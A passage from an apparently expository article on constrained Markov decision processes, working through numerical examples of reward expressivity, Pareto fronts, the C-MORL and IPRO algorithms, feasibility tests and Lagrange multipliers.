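If randomisation is unacceptable, the right weights may not exist. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* notes that decisions made by chance, such as what each visitor to a website sees, are hard to account for or reproduce. Suppose the policy must always choose the same action and needs a safety return of at least 7. Only C and E qualify, and E is better because its task return is 4.5, compared with 2 for C. But E needs a safety weight above 1.79 to outscore B and below 1.56 to outscore C, so it never maximises a weighted sum.

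### Which rankings a single reward can produce

Skalse and Abate mainly require a reward to rank all policies correctly, which is stricter than requiring it to identify the best ones. They do this because training in a complex environment seldom finds the best policy. If a robot's training ends with one of several mediocre policies, the reward should at least favour the better ones.

If a single Markovian reward can rank policies in the desired order, then some weighted sum of the original rewards provably produces the same ranking. This theorem assumes that the states, actions, transition probabilities, starting probabilities and discount factor all stay the same. It resembles a result by the economist John Harsanyi, who showed in 1955 that under certain conditions a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

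The ranking for a problem with one bound puts policies that meet the bound above those that miss it. It orders the first group by return on the maximised objective and the second by return on the constrained objective, with higher returns better in both. A single reward can produce this ranking only in trivial cases, where both rewards already rank policies in the same order, every policy meets the bound, or no policy exceeds it.

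In the five-action example with a safety bound of 5, B should rank above A, and the mixture of 25% A and 75% B should rank above both. But if each action has a single reward, as it does under a weighted sum, the mixture's score is a weighted average of the scores of A and B, so it can't be higher than both.

The same argument applies when the only goal is to meet the bounds. With bounds of 4 on task and 5 on safety, A and C each miss one bound, but an even mixture of them meets both. Skalse and Abate prove that no single reward can rank policies by the number of bounds they meet, unless every policy meets the same bounds.

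This standard can be criticized for demanding more than a CMDP specifies. The usual definition of a CMDP does not rank infeasible policies, so Skalse and Abate had to choose an order for them. The argument with A and B does not depend on that order, because it only requires the mixture to rank above both, as it does in any ranking that agrees with the CMDP.

*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) defines a task as a set of acceptable policies and a set of unacceptable ones, with no ranking of policies. A CMDP expresses the task if all the acceptable policies are feasible and none of the unacceptable ones are. For a single reward, the acceptable policies must be the optimal ones rather than the feasible ones, and again no unacceptable policy may be among them. According to Skalse and Abate's summary, Miura shows that CMDPs can express strictly more of these tasks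 than single rewards can.

For example, suppose an agent spends half its time in each of two rooms, whatever it does, and can go left or right in each. It should go in the same direction in both rooms. If "always left" and "always right" are both optimal under a single reward, then both directions are optimal in each room, so going left in one room and right in the other is also optimal. Bounds on a second reward can exclude these mixed policies. Suppose this reward is 1 for going left in the first room, −1 for going left in the second and 0 for going right. "Always left" and "always right" then both have an average return of 0, while the two mixed deterministic policies have returns of ½ and −½. Of the four deterministic policies, only the two acceptable ones have a return that is at least 0 and at most 0.

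Even so, bounds on returns can't express every task. A policy that tosses a separate coin in each room also has a return of 0, although it goes in different directions half the time.

*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares the policy rankings that 17 ways of specifying objectives can produce. One of these ways applies an arbitrary function to the vector of expected returns, so it can express the ranking with one bound. In the five-action example, we could score a policy by its safety return if that is below 5, and by its task return plus 3 otherwise. A then scores 2, B scores 10 and the best mixture scores 10.75.

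Subramani and colleagues find no formalism that is both more expressive than all the others and easy to optimise with current techniques. Some formalisms can express everything that those below them in the comparison can, but they suspect that none of these more expressive formalisms is tractable in general. But a ranking that a single reward can't produce may still be learnable. Skalse and Abate point out that specialised algorithms already exist for several such objectives, including maximisation under a constraint.

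### Does a richer state or a non-linear utility help?

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes tasks that no Markovian reward can express. One of them requires a particular action in a state that the agent never reaches. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) replies that policies which differ only in unreachable states have the same outcomes, so there is no reason to prefer one to another. This is a good reply to that example, but a defender of the reward hypothesis can't use it to dismiss the preferences in the CMDPs above as unreasonable, because the policies there have different return vectors.

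A stronger objection comes from expected utility theory. Bowling and colleagues build on the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which describe consistent preferences between lotteries. One axiom, independence, implies that if B is better than A, then B is also better than any lottery between them. The CMDP violates independence because it ranks a lottery between A and B above both.

How persuasive this is depends on whether the policy draws once per run or at every step. With one draw per run, someone who considers runs of only A unacceptable has little reason to prefer the lottery to B. With a draw at every step, a long run averages about (7.75, 5), which is a different outcome from a run of only A or only B, so preferring it is consistent with the axioms. The monitoring problem is similar, since dividing a run between regions is different from picking one region at random. These preferences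 are about whole runs, so a reward that depends only on the current step can't capture them.

One could therefore try a non-linear utility function, such as the score from the five-action example. The score is 10.75 when it is applied to the average returns of the best mixture. When it is applied to each step separately, A scores 2 and B scores 10, so the same mixture averages 8, which is worse than the 10 from always choosing B. Only the per-step scores add up over time as rewards do. Roijers and colleagues explain that methods based on the Bellman equation need this additivity because the equation splits a return into the current reward and the value of what follows.

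Replacing the rewards with a different set doesn't solve the problem either. Skalse and Abate prove that when γ is at least 0.5, two Markovian rewards that rank all conceivable runs in the same order have the same returns up to a positive scale factor and a constant. This rules out a reward whose return is, for example, the logarithm of another reward's return. They mention an exception for tree-shaped environments, where each state can be reached in only one way, so a reward that depends on the state can also depend on the history.

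This suggests adding the relevant history to the state. Suppose a run of the five-action example lasts four steps and the state includes the task and safety totals so far. A single reward at the end could equal the average task return, minus a large penalty if the average safety return is below 5. The best run then uses A once and B three times, for an average task return of 7.75 and an average safety return of 5. The resulting policy is deterministic, and the reward can be defined without knowing that policy in advance.

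But the task has changed, because the bound now applies to every run instead of the average over runs. In a three-step run, choosing A once and B twice gives an average safety return of only 4.67, which is below the bound. The best permitted run uses A, B and E once each and has an average task return of 7.17. The original CMDP allows an average task return of 7.75, however short the runs are.

The state space also grows. Even if the state records only how often the agent has chosen each of the five actions, and not their order, it can take about 4.6 million values after 100 steps. Roijers and colleagues warn that this kind of growth can make the converted problem intractable. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that history-based rewards are important, but note that using them raises the question of whether the state space must change too.

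Calvo-Fullana and colleagues use a more compact record, adding only the current weights to the state. In the monitoring problem, each weight reflects how far the agent has fallen behind on its required time in one region. The agent maximises a single weighted reward at any moment, but the rule that updates the weights still contains the original bounds.

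## How do constrained solutions relate to the Pareto front?

With a safety bound of 5, the CMDP in the five-action example has the solution (7.75, 5), a point on the Pareto front between A and B. A different bound gives a different point. The ε-constraint method, a standard technique in multi-objective optimisation, relies on this. It maximises one objective with a lower bound on each of the others, then repeats with different bounds. When the objectives are returns in the same Markov decision process, each of these problems is a CMDP, and the bounds (the ε in the method's name) are its θᵢ.

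### Which solutions are Pareto optimal

Every solution of a CMDP is at least weakly Pareto optimal. If another policy did strictly better than the solution on every objective, it would also meet all the bounds and have a higher return on the maximised objective, so the solution would not be optimal for the CMDP.

If all the solutions have the same return vector, they are Pareto optimal. A policy that dominated one of them would do at least as well on every objective, so it would meet the bounds and be a solution too. But its return vector would be different, which contradicts the assumption.

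Conversely, every Pareto optimal policy solves the CMDP whose bounds are the policy's own returns, whichever objective one maximises. The policy meets those bounds, and any other policy that met them and had a higher return on the maximised objective would dominate it. This is impossible because a Pareto optimal policy cannot be dominated.

None of these proofs requires policies to randomise, so they also hold when the policy has to be deterministic. They do require an exact solution, which training a neural network rarely provides. Chehade and colleagues maximise helpfulness subject to a threshold on harmlessness, so an exact solution to their problem would be at least weakly Pareto optimal. The same is true of MOPO, another method for language models, which is described in a later section.

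### Solutions that waste something

The first section's example of weak Pareto optimality was a sixth action with the return vector (10, 1), which we call F. If we lower the safety bound to 1, then A, F and all their mixtures solve the CMDP, because they meet the bound and have the highest possible task return, 10. Only A is Pareto optimal, but a solver may still return F, which gives up a unit of safety without increasing the task return.

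The cause is a tie on the maximised objective. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example, in which two actions both earn 0.8 under the first reward but earn 0.7 and 0.2 under the second. It also proves that every constrained solution is Pareto optimal if, for every policy that is not Pareto optimal, some Pareto optimal policy does strictly better on all objectives. F fails this condition because no policy has a task return above 10.

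With randomised policies, a constrained solution is Pareto optimal if all the right weights from the previous section are positive. This is because it maximises a weighted sum with positive weights, and any policy that dominated it would have a higher sum. With a safety bound of 5, the right safety weight is 0.75, so the solution is Pareto optimal. With a bound of 1, lowering the bound further would not raise the task return, so the right safety weight is 0 and the solution may or may not be Pareto optimal.

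Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, prove a more general result. If a scoring rule always gives a higher score when one objective improves and the others stay the same, then the policy with the best score is Pareto optimal. A CMDP does not rank policies this way, because exceeding a bound does not improve a policy's rank.

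One remedy is to solve a second CMDP that keeps the task return at 10 and maximises safety, which gives A. In *Divide and Conquer*, Röpke, Reymond and colleagues (2025) solve only one problem, in which they put a bound on every objective and maximise the sum of the returns. A policy that dominated the solution would meet the same bounds and have a higher sum, so the solution must be Pareto optimal. With bounds of 10 on task and 1 on safety, A's sum is 12 and F's is 11.

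Maximising the sum of the returns reintroduces an exchange rate between task and safety, but only among policies that meet the bounds. With lower bounds of 4 on task and 5 on safety, this selects B, whose returns add up to 13. Maximising the task return alone would give 7.75 on task and 5 on safety, which add up to 12.75.

### Moving a bound and changing a weight

The safety bound can take any value from 2, which is A's safety return, to 9, which is C's. Below 2 the solution is still A, and above 9 the problem is infeasible. In between, raising the bound traces the whole front:

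| Safety bound | Best randomised policy | Task return | Best deterministic policy | Task return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A | 10 | A | 10 |
| 3 | 75% A, 25% B | 9.25 | B | 7 |
| 4 | 50% A, 50% B | 8.5 | B | 7 |
| 5 | 25% A, 75% B | 7.75 | B | 7 |
| 6 | B | 7 | B | 7 |
| 7 | 67% B, 33% C | 5.33 | E | 4.5 |
| 8 | 33% B, 67% C | 3.67 | C | 2 |
| 9 | C | 2 | C | 2 |

We can repeat this with weights that add up to 1, raising the weight on safety from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The best action is A for the first five weights, B for the next two and C for the last four, so the eleven runs find only three different return vectors.

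When policies can randomise, maximising a weighted sum of the objectives can in principle yield any Pareto optimal policy. The front is concave, meaning that it never bends inwards, and Qiu and colleagues prove that the policies that maximise a weighted sum for some set of positive weights are exactly the Pareto optimal ones. If some weights may be zero, the maximising policies are exactly the weakly Pareto optimal ones. But Qiu and colleagues consider weighted sums hard to control because of ties like the one between A and B in the previous section.

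This is less of a problem with two objectives. Once a few weights have produced A, B and C, mixing neighbouring policies gives every point in between. With three objectives, working out which corners to join is harder. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, explain that the front then consists of flat faces, edges and corners, and that a list of the corners doesn't directly give the rest.

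### Points that no weights can reach

If only deterministic policies are allowed, some Pareto optimal policies, such as E, don't maximise any weighted sum (see the previous section). But E is the best deterministic policy for any safety bound above 6 and up to 7.4. By the third proof above, such a bound exists for every Pareto optimal policy, whatever the shape of the front.

If randomising is acceptable, missing E does no harm, because an even mixture of B and C dominates it. Röpke and colleagues give safety, accountability and ease of interpretation as reasons to prefer deterministic policies, with medical treatment protocols as one example.

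A deterministic policy that depends on its past actions can replace some of the mixtures lost without randomisation. Röpke and colleagues describe a robot that can either collect a package, with reward (3, 0), or deliver one, with reward (0, 3). With γ = 0.5, always collecting has the return vector (6, 0) and always delivering has (0, 6). Alternating between the two, starting with a collection, has (4, 2). Memory therefore gives deterministic policies new trade-offs here, although it adds nothing to randomised policies.

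Tchebycheff scalarisation, which Qiu and colleagues recommend, can also find points like E without using bounds. It measures how far each return falls short of the best possible return on that objective, multiplies these shortfalls by weights, and minimises the largest result. In the five-action example, the best possible returns are 10 and 9. If a shortfall in safety counts three times as much as one in task, the largest weighted shortfall is 5.5 for E, 8 for C, 9 for B, 10.5 for D and 21 for A, so E is best.

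Minimising this score is close to solving a CMDP. A score of at most 5.5 means a task return of at least 4.5 and a safety return of at least 7.17, so minimising the score amounts to raising both bounds together until no policy can meet higher ones. The method has the same problem with ties, since Qiu and colleagues can guarantee only weak Pareto optimality unless the solution is unique.

### C-MORL: filling gaps in the front

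Solving a CMDP for every combination of bounds becomes impractical as the number of objectives grows. With ten levels for each bound, two objectives require solving ten problems, but nine objectives require 100 million. *Efficient Discovery of Pareto Front for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proposes an algorithm, C-MORL, that solves constrained problems only where the front has gaps.

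The first stage trains a few policies, each on a weighted sum of the objectives with fixed weights. One test with two objectives uses six policies, with the weight on the first objective going from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2.

The second stage starts by finding the policies in the emptiest parts of the front. For each objective, C-MORL takes the difference between the returns of a policy's two neighbours and divides it by the full range. The sum over objectives is the policy's crowd distance. Among A, B, C and E, for example, B has a crowd distance of 1.46 and E has 1.05, so B comes first. C-MORL always includes the policies that are best on a single objective.

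From each selected policy, C-MORL then maximises one objective at a time, with a lower bound on every other objective equal to a fraction β of its current return. Starting from B with β = 0.9, maximising the task return requires a safety return of at least 5.4 and gives (7.45, 5.4). The next step requires a safety return of at least 0.9 × 5.4 = 4.86 and gives (7.86, 4.86). Maximising safety instead moves the policy along the front towards C. This rule does not suit negative returns, because a current return of −10 gives a bound of −9, which the current policy already misses.

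Liu and colleagues prove that a stricter rule for setting the bounds guarantees Pareto optimality. They don't use it in practice because it could exclude some Pareto optimal policies and would require evaluating every policy at each step.

Experiments compared C-MORL with six other algorithms on ten tasks with two to nine objectives, including simulated robots and building heating. Not all six ran on every task. The main measure was hypervolume, the size of the region between a fixed reference point and the front. C-MORL had the highest average hypervolume on all ten tasks, but some differences were tiny. On a two-objective walking task, it scored 3.13 ± 0.20, compared with 3.10 ± 0.25 for GPI-LS, an algorithm based on weighted sums.

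Liu and colleagues report that C-MORL achieves hypervolumes up to 35% larger than those of the baselines. This figure matches the comparison with GPI-LS on a hopping robot with three objectives, where C-MORL scored 2.29 and GPI-LS scored 1.70. The best baseline on that task, MORL/D, scored 1.94, so C-MORL's lead over it was 18%.

On the task with nine objectives, C-MORL scored 7.93 and Q-Pensieve 7.28, while three other algorithms exceeded the 100-hour time limit. C-MORL also had the highest expected utility on nine of the ten tasks. Expected utility is the average of the best weighted sum over many sets of weights, so finding a policy like E does not raise it.

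The evidence for C-MORL's individual design choices is weaker. On the walking task, changing β from 0.5 to 0.9 raised the hypervolume only from 3.05 to 3.08, with a spread of about 0.25. On a three-objective version of the task, selecting policies by crowd distance instead of at random raised the hypervolume from 3.91 to 4.10, but each method had only three runs.

C-MORL's running time grows linearly with the number of objectives if the number of selected policies, the number of steps and the time per step stay fixed. This is an advantage over a grid of bounds, but the same number of policies may not cover a nine-objective front as closely as a two-objective one.

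### IPRO: ruling out regions

Röpke and colleagues' algorithm, Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation (IPRO), guarantees how closely the policies it finds cover the Pareto front. It solves a series of constrained problems and uses each result to rule out part of the space of return vectors.

Suppose the policy in the five-action example must be deterministic. Maximising each objective separately gives A and C. Any other Pareto optimal policy must have a task return between 2 and 10 and a safety return between 2 and 9, which leaves a rectangle to search. IPRO adds a small tolerance, say 0.1, to both coordinates of the rectangle's lower corner and uses the results as lower bounds. It then searches for a Pareto optimal policy that meets them. One way is to maximise the sum of the returns under those bounds.

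The first problem thus has bounds of 2.1 on both objectives. B, D and E are feasible, and B has the highest sum. Everything that B dominates is now irrelevant, including D. Nothing can dominate B either, so two smaller rectangles remain. IPRO continues with the larger one:

| Problem | Lower corner (task, safety) | Policy found | Rectangles left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 2) | B | 2 |
| 2 | (2, 6) | E | 3 |
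| 3 | (7, 2) | None | 2 |
| 4 | (2, 7.4) | None | 1 |
| 5 | (4.5, 6) | None | 0 |

After five problems, IPRO has found A, B, C and E, which make up the complete front for deterministic policies. Even a problem with no solution rules out a rectangle.

IPRO can also stop early with a known maximum error. After the first problem, the upper corners of the two remaining rectangles are (10, 6) and (7, 9), and each is within 3 of B on both objectives. Any missing Pareto optimal policy is therefore within 3 of a known one. The actual distance is 2.5, between E and B on the task objective.

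With a positive tolerance, IPRO always finishes after a finite number of problems, and the result covers the front to within that tolerance. The maximum number of problems is

k₁ × k₂ × … × k_d − (k₁ − 1) × (k₂ − 1) × … × (k_d − 1),

where d is the number of objectives and kⱼ is the range of objective j divided by the tolerance, rounded up. If every kⱼ is 100, this is 199 for two objectives, 29,701 for three and about 3.9 million for four. Real fronts may need far fewer, as the example shows, but the worst case grows exponentially with the number of objectives.

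Each problem can also be hard to solve, depending on which policies are allowed. If policies can be randomised, a CMDP with known transition probabilities and finitely many states and actions can be solved in polynomial time. But finding the best deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is NP-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm for it is known.

When a neural network does the search, IPRO may also wrongly treat the bounds as impossible to meet. IPRO goes back and corrects the search if a later result contradicts an earlier one, but an error that no later result contradicts can leave part of the front permanently missing.

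Röpke and colleagues test IPRO with three standard reinforcement learning algorithms, DQN, A2C and PPO, rather than a CMDP solver. The algorithms maximise the Tchebycheff score plus a small weighted sum that breaks ties. The baselines are GPI-LS and Envelope, which rely on weighted sums, and Pareto Conditioned Networks (PCN), which Reymond and colleagues designed for deterministic environments. The following table gives the largest distance from any point on the front to the nearest policy found, averaged over five runs. Lower is better.

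| Task | Objectives | IPRO with PPO | IPRO with A2C | IPRO with DQN | PCN | GPI-LS | Envelope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea Treasure | 2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 28.6 |
| Minecart | 3 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 1.11 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| MO-Reacher | 4 | 5.75 | 2.84 | 15.02 | 18.95 | 8.5 | 11.41 |

In Deep Sea Treasure, a submarine looks for treasure while trying to save fuel. Some of its Pareto optimal policies are like E, so GPI-LS and Envelope can't find them. Minecart was designed to have a front that weighted sums can cover, and GPI-LS and Envelope do best there. MO-Reacher's front is also mostly of that kind, yet IPRO with A2C or PPO comes closest to it. IPRO often needs more training data than the baselines because it learns one policy at a time. The true front is unknown in general, so Röpke and colleagues estimated it by combining the results of all the algorithms.

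### Using the front to solve a CMDP

One can also compute the front first. Li and colleagues start with one deterministic Pareto optimal policy, which they find by maximising a weighted sum with positive weights. They then evaluate every deterministic policy that differs from it in a single state and discard the dominated ones. They use the rest to find the edges and faces of the front that meet at the current policy, and next examine the policies at the other corners of those faces.

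This works because the policies at neighbouring corners of the front almost always differ in only one state. The algorithm solves only one MDP from scratch and runs one round per corner. The number of corners can be very large, as Etessami and colleagues showed for a related type of objective.

Luo and Pappas prove similar results for long-run averages. They assume that under any policy, the process eventually settles into a single group of states that it keeps revisiting. The monitoring problem from the previous section violates this assumption, because under a policy of staying put in both R₁ and R₂, the agent can end up in either one.

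With two objectives, the corners are enough to solve a CMDP for any feasible bound. If the bound lies between the safety returns of two neighbouring corners, the solution is a mixture of their policies. When the process has several states, Luo and Pappas give a formula that converts each policy's share of the mixture into action probabilities. If b is the first policy's share, then in the one state where the two policies differ, the mixture takes the first policy's action with probability

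α = b·ν₁ / (b·ν₁ + (1 − b)·ν₂),

where ν₁ and ν₂ are the shares of time that the two policies spend in that state.

The formula also works with discounted time. In the two-state example with γ = 1/3, always moving right spends two thirds of discounted time on the left, and always staying spends all of it there. A return vector 60% of the way from staying to moving therefore gives α = 0.4/(0.4 + 0.4) = 0.5, which is the coin-tossing policy from the first section.

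Luo and Pappas apply their results to a sensor with limited energy that must decide when to transmit over an unreliable channel. Here, each corner of the front comes from a threshold policy, so they can calculate the whole front without solving any MDP.

In reinforcement learning, Huang and colleagues (2022) use multi-objective methods to solve a constrained problem. Liu and colleagues describe this method as improving policies for particular weights, and contrast it with C-MORL, which solves constrained problems to find the Pareto front.

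If training has produced a set of policies, a user can choose the best policy that meets the bounds, or mix two policies for a higher return. If the bounds change, the user can choose or mix again without further training.

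## Can the bounds be met, and what if they cannot?

Someone who sets bounds of 8 on task and 5 on safety may not know whether any policy meets both, even though action A meets the first and B, C, D and E meet the second. If they know the transition probabilities, they can find out with the linear programme from the first section.

### The linear programme

The unknowns are the shares of discounted time ν(s, a), one for each pair of state and action. They have to satisfy

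Σₐ ν(s, a) = (1−γ) · μ(s) + γ · Σ ν(s′, a′) · P(s | s′, a′) for every state s,

Σ ν(s, a) · rᵢ(s, a) ≥ (1−γ) · θᵢ for every bound i,

ν(s, a) ≥ 0 for every pair (s, a).

The first line contains the flow equations from the first section. The second line adds one inequality for each bound, with the factor 1−γ from the formula for the return. A CMDP also maximises Σ ν(s, a) · r₀(s, a), but checking feasibility requires no objective. The bounds are feasible exactly when the system has a solution.

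In the two-state example with γ = 1/3 and a start on the left, let x be the share of time spent staying left, y the share spent moving and z the share spent on the right. The flow equations x + y = 2/3 + x/3 and z = y/3 + z/3 imply that z = y/2 and that y is between 0 and 2/3. The bound on r₁ is −y + z ≥ 2θ₁/3, or −y/2 ≥ 2θ₁/3, so the problem is feasible exactly when θ₁ is at most 0. With θ₁ = −0.3, y can be at most 0.4. Maximising r₀ means maximising y + z, so the solution is the coin-tossing policy, with x = 0.4, y = 0.4 and z = 0.2.

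Algorithms can solve linear programmes in polynomial time, and this one has only one equation per state and one inequality per bound. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* adds the caveat that the problem should be well conditioned. If a tiny change in a bound determines whether the problem is feasible, rounding errors can produce the wrong answer. With a single bound, a simpler test is to maximise that objective alone, as in an ordinary MDP, and compare the result with the bound.

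### Deterministic policies

The linear programme allows randomised policies. If the policy has to be deterministic, even testing feasibility is NP-hard. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* proves this with Hamiltonian cycles. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network that visits every point exactly once and returns to the start, and deciding whether a network has one is a classic NP-complete problem. The proof turns any network with N points into a feasibility problem:

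1. Each point becomes a state, and each outgoing link becomes an action that leads to the next point with certainty.
2. One point, s₀, is the start. Every step that leaves s₀ earns 1, all other steps earn 0, and γ is ½.
3. A deterministic policy either never returns to s₀, for a return of 1, or returns every m steps, for a return of 1 + γᵐ + γ²ᵐ + …, which is 1/(1 − γᵐ).
4. A policy that returns to s₀ can't visit another point twice on the way, because it would make the same choice there again and go round in circles. So m is at most N, and it equals N only if the route is a Hamiltonian cycle.
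5. The bounds require a return of exactly 1/(1 − γᴺ). This takes two lower bounds, one on the reward and one on its negative.

With four points, for example, the return has to be 16/15. The lower bound on the reward excludes policies that never come back to s₀, and the bound on its negative excludes loops of one, two or three steps, whose returns are 2, 4/3 and 8/7. A fast feasibility test for deterministic policies would therefore also be a fast test for Hamiltonian cycles.

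A randomised policy can meet these bounds even when the network has no Hamiltonian cycle. Suppose the only link from s₀ leads to a, the links from a lead to s₀ and b, and b and c lead only to each other. This network has no Hamiltonian cycle, because a route that reaches b can never return to s₀. But a policy that goes from a back to s₀ with probability ¼ has a return of 1/(1 − ¼ · ¼) = 16/15.

### Several discount factors

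The linear programme also works only if all objectives share a discount factor. With two discount factors, a policy has two occupancy measures, and requiring both to come from the same policy is not a linear constraint.

Feinberg's *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles* (2000) proves that finding the best policy that depends only on the current state is then NP-hard, even if the policy can randomise. According to *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, checking whether the bounds can be met is already NP-hard with m states and 2m − 1 bounds that have distinct discount factors.

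The four-point network suggests why. The randomised policy matches the return of a Hamiltonian cycle when γ is ½, but not when γ is ¼, where its return is 64/63 and the cycle's is 256/255. Adding bounds at more discount factors therefore leaves fewer policies that can match a Hamiltonian cycle's returns without following one.

Restricting policies to the current state matters when the objectives have different discount factors, unlike when they share one. *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* proves that if the problem is feasible, some optimal policy uses rules that may randomise and change from step to step at first, then settles on a fixed deterministic rule. The step number is useful because the balance between objectives changes over time. After 20 steps, a discount factor of 0.9 still leaves 12% of a reward's value, while a discount factor of 0.5 leaves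 about a millionth.

Dolgov and Durfee (2005), in *Stationary Deterministic Policies for Constrained MDPs*, search for deterministic policies under several discount factors using a mixed integer programme, which is a linear programme in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Solvers for such programmes exist, but no known solver runs in polynomial time on all of them.

### The worst margin

The linear programme can test whether the bounds are feasible, and a small change to it also shows by how much they can be met or missed. The margin on an objective is its return minus its lower bound. The changed programme adds one unknown, t, constrains every margin to be at least t, and maximises t. Its solution gives a policy whose smallest margin is as large as possible, and the maximum t equals that margin. The bounds are feasible exactly when this maximum is at least 0.

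With bounds of 8 on task and 5 on safety, the margins are (2, −3) for A and (−1, 1) for B. A policy that chooses A with probability p and B otherwise has margins of −1 + 3p and 1 − 4p. The first rises with p and the second falls, so the worse of the two is highest when they are equal, at p = 2/7. This is the best mixture, and it misses each bound by 1/7.

Weighting the task margin by 4/7 and the safety margin by 3/7 shows that no other policy does better. The weighted margin is −1/7 for A and B and lower for C, D and E, so it is at most −1/7 for every mixture. The smaller of the two margins can't exceed their weighted average, so every policy misses at least one bound by 1/7 or more. The two weights therefore give a short, easily checked proof that the problem is infeasible.

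Gattami and colleagues describe the same test as a game. They subtract each bound from its reward, so that every requirement becomes a return of at least 0. The agent plays against an opponent who picks one objective for the whole run, and receives that objective's reward. The opponent picks the objective with the worst margin, so the best result the agent can guarantee is the largest worst margin it can achieve.

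Changing the units can change the policy but not the sign of the result. If we measured safety in units a tenth as large, the best mixture would use A 25.6% of the time instead of 28.6%. It would miss the task bound by 0.23 and the safety bound by only 0.02 in the original units.

### Slater's condition

Slater's condition, also known as strict feasibility, requires some policy to exceed every bound by a positive margin. In other words, the highest worst margin must be above 0:

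| Task bound | Safety bound | Highest worst margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 5 | 1/7 | Strictly feasible |
| 7.75 | 5 | 0 | Feasible, but only just |
| 8 | 5 | −1/7 | Infeasible |

A linear programme doesn't need Slater's condition, but most theory about learning does. For example, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) assume it in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* when they prove that the right weights still recover the best return with continuous states and actions. *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026), a paper on training several agents under shared constraints, also assumes the condition and describes it as standard.

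One reason is that the condition limits how large the right weights can be. Suppose the best return in a CMDP is V*, and another policy has a return of V′ on the maximised objective and exceeds every bound by at least c. With the right weights, no policy's weighted score is above V*. The second policy scores at least V′ plus c times the sum of the weights, so that sum is at most (V* − V′)/c. In the five-action example with a safety bound of 5, action C exceeds the bound by 4 and has a task return of 2. The right weight is therefore at most (7.75 − 2)/4, or about 1.44, and its actual value is 0.75. With a safety bound of 9, no policy exceeds the bound, and every weight from 5/3 upwards is right. An algorithm that searches for the weights then has no upper limit for its search.

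A margin also leaves room for errors in the learner's estimates of the returns. To be confident of meeting a bound of 5, the learner might have to aim for 5.1, which is possible only if some policy has a safety return of at least 5.1. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) therefore separates the goal of finding a nearly optimal policy with no violation from that of finding one that may violate the bound slightly.

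The second goal, which permits a small violation of the bounds, is easier. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) lowers the bound by a quarter of the permitted violation before solving the estimated problem, leaving the rest to cover errors. *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (2025) studies problems where the bounds must hold for a range of transition probabilities. Without strict feasibility, its algorithm needs somewhat more iterations and guarantees only that the violation is at most ε.

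### Infeasible bounds during training

If the transition probabilities are unknown, the linear programme cannot be set up, so infeasibility has to be detected during training. Many algorithms keep a Lagrange multiplier for each bound, a weight that rises while the policy misses the bound and falls while the policy exceeds it. If the bounds are infeasible, the multipliers do not converge.

With bounds of 8 and 5, for instance, four times the task shortfall plus three times the safety shortfall is at least 1 for every policy. (A shortfall is negative when the policy exceeds the bound.) If each update adds 0.01 times the corresponding shortfall to each multiplier, then four times the task multiplier plus three times the safety multiplier rises by at least 0.01 per update for as long as training continues. After 10,000 updates, this sum is at least 100.

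Growing multipliers also reduce the influence of the maximised objective. Suppose the goal is to maximise the task return with a safety return of at least 10, but the highest achievable safety return is 9. Once the safety multiplier exceeds 5/3, the best policy is always C, and the task return has almost no influence.

Multipliers also grow in feasible problems. *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019) trains simulated and real machines with a lower bound on task success. The agent doesn't know how to do the task at first, so it misses the bound and the multiplier rises. Large multipliers can then make training unstable, which slows learning further. To prevent this, the paper adjusts only the relative weights of reward and cost, so that the weighted total stays within a fixed range. This helps with stability, but it doesn't show whether the bound is feasible.

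Some algorithms cap the multipliers. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, keeps each one between 0 and a fixed maximum. A multiplier that stays at its cap may mean that the bound is infeasible, that the agent needs more training, or that the cap is too low. For example, with a feasible safety bound of 5, a cap of 0.5 would leave the policy at A, with a safety return of 2, because the correct multiplier is 0.75.

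A policy that meets the bounds proves that they are feasible, apart from measurement error, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that they are infeasible. A better policy might exist that training hasn't found or that the neural network can't represent.

Training on each constrained objective alone is still worthwhile. If even that falls well short of the bound, this training method probably can't meet it. But passing this test on every objective doesn't show that one policy can meet all the bounds. Bounds of 8 on task and 5 on safety both pass, but they do so through different policies, since A has a task return of 10 and C has a safety return of 9. Training on the worst margin is a better check because it tests all the bounds together.

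### Choosing what to give up

With bounds of 8 and 5, four times the task return plus three times the safety return would have to be at least 47, but its maximum is 46. The reductions in the bounds have to close this gap of 1. Lowering the task bound by 1/4 is enough, as is lowering the safety bound by 1/3 or both bounds by 1/7. Different rules choose different compromises:

| Rule | Task return | Safety return |
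|---|---|---|
| Meet the task bound first | 8 | 4.67 |
| Meet the safety bound first | 7.75 | 5 |
| Minimise the worst shortfall | 7.86 | 4.86 |
| Minimise the sum of squared shortfalls | 7.84 | 4.88 |
| The same, with squared safety shortfalls counting ten times | 7.76 | 4.98 |

Minimising the worst shortfall needs no further input from the designer, but it assumes that a shortfall of one unit is equally bad on every objective. This assumption is reasonable if the objectives are the same quantity for different people, and a later section discusses the method as a fairness criterion. It is less reasonable for a task objective and a safety objective, unless somebody has chosen the units to make their shortfalls comparable. The method also considers any objective to be maximised only after making the worst shortfall as small as possible.

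### Ranking the bounds

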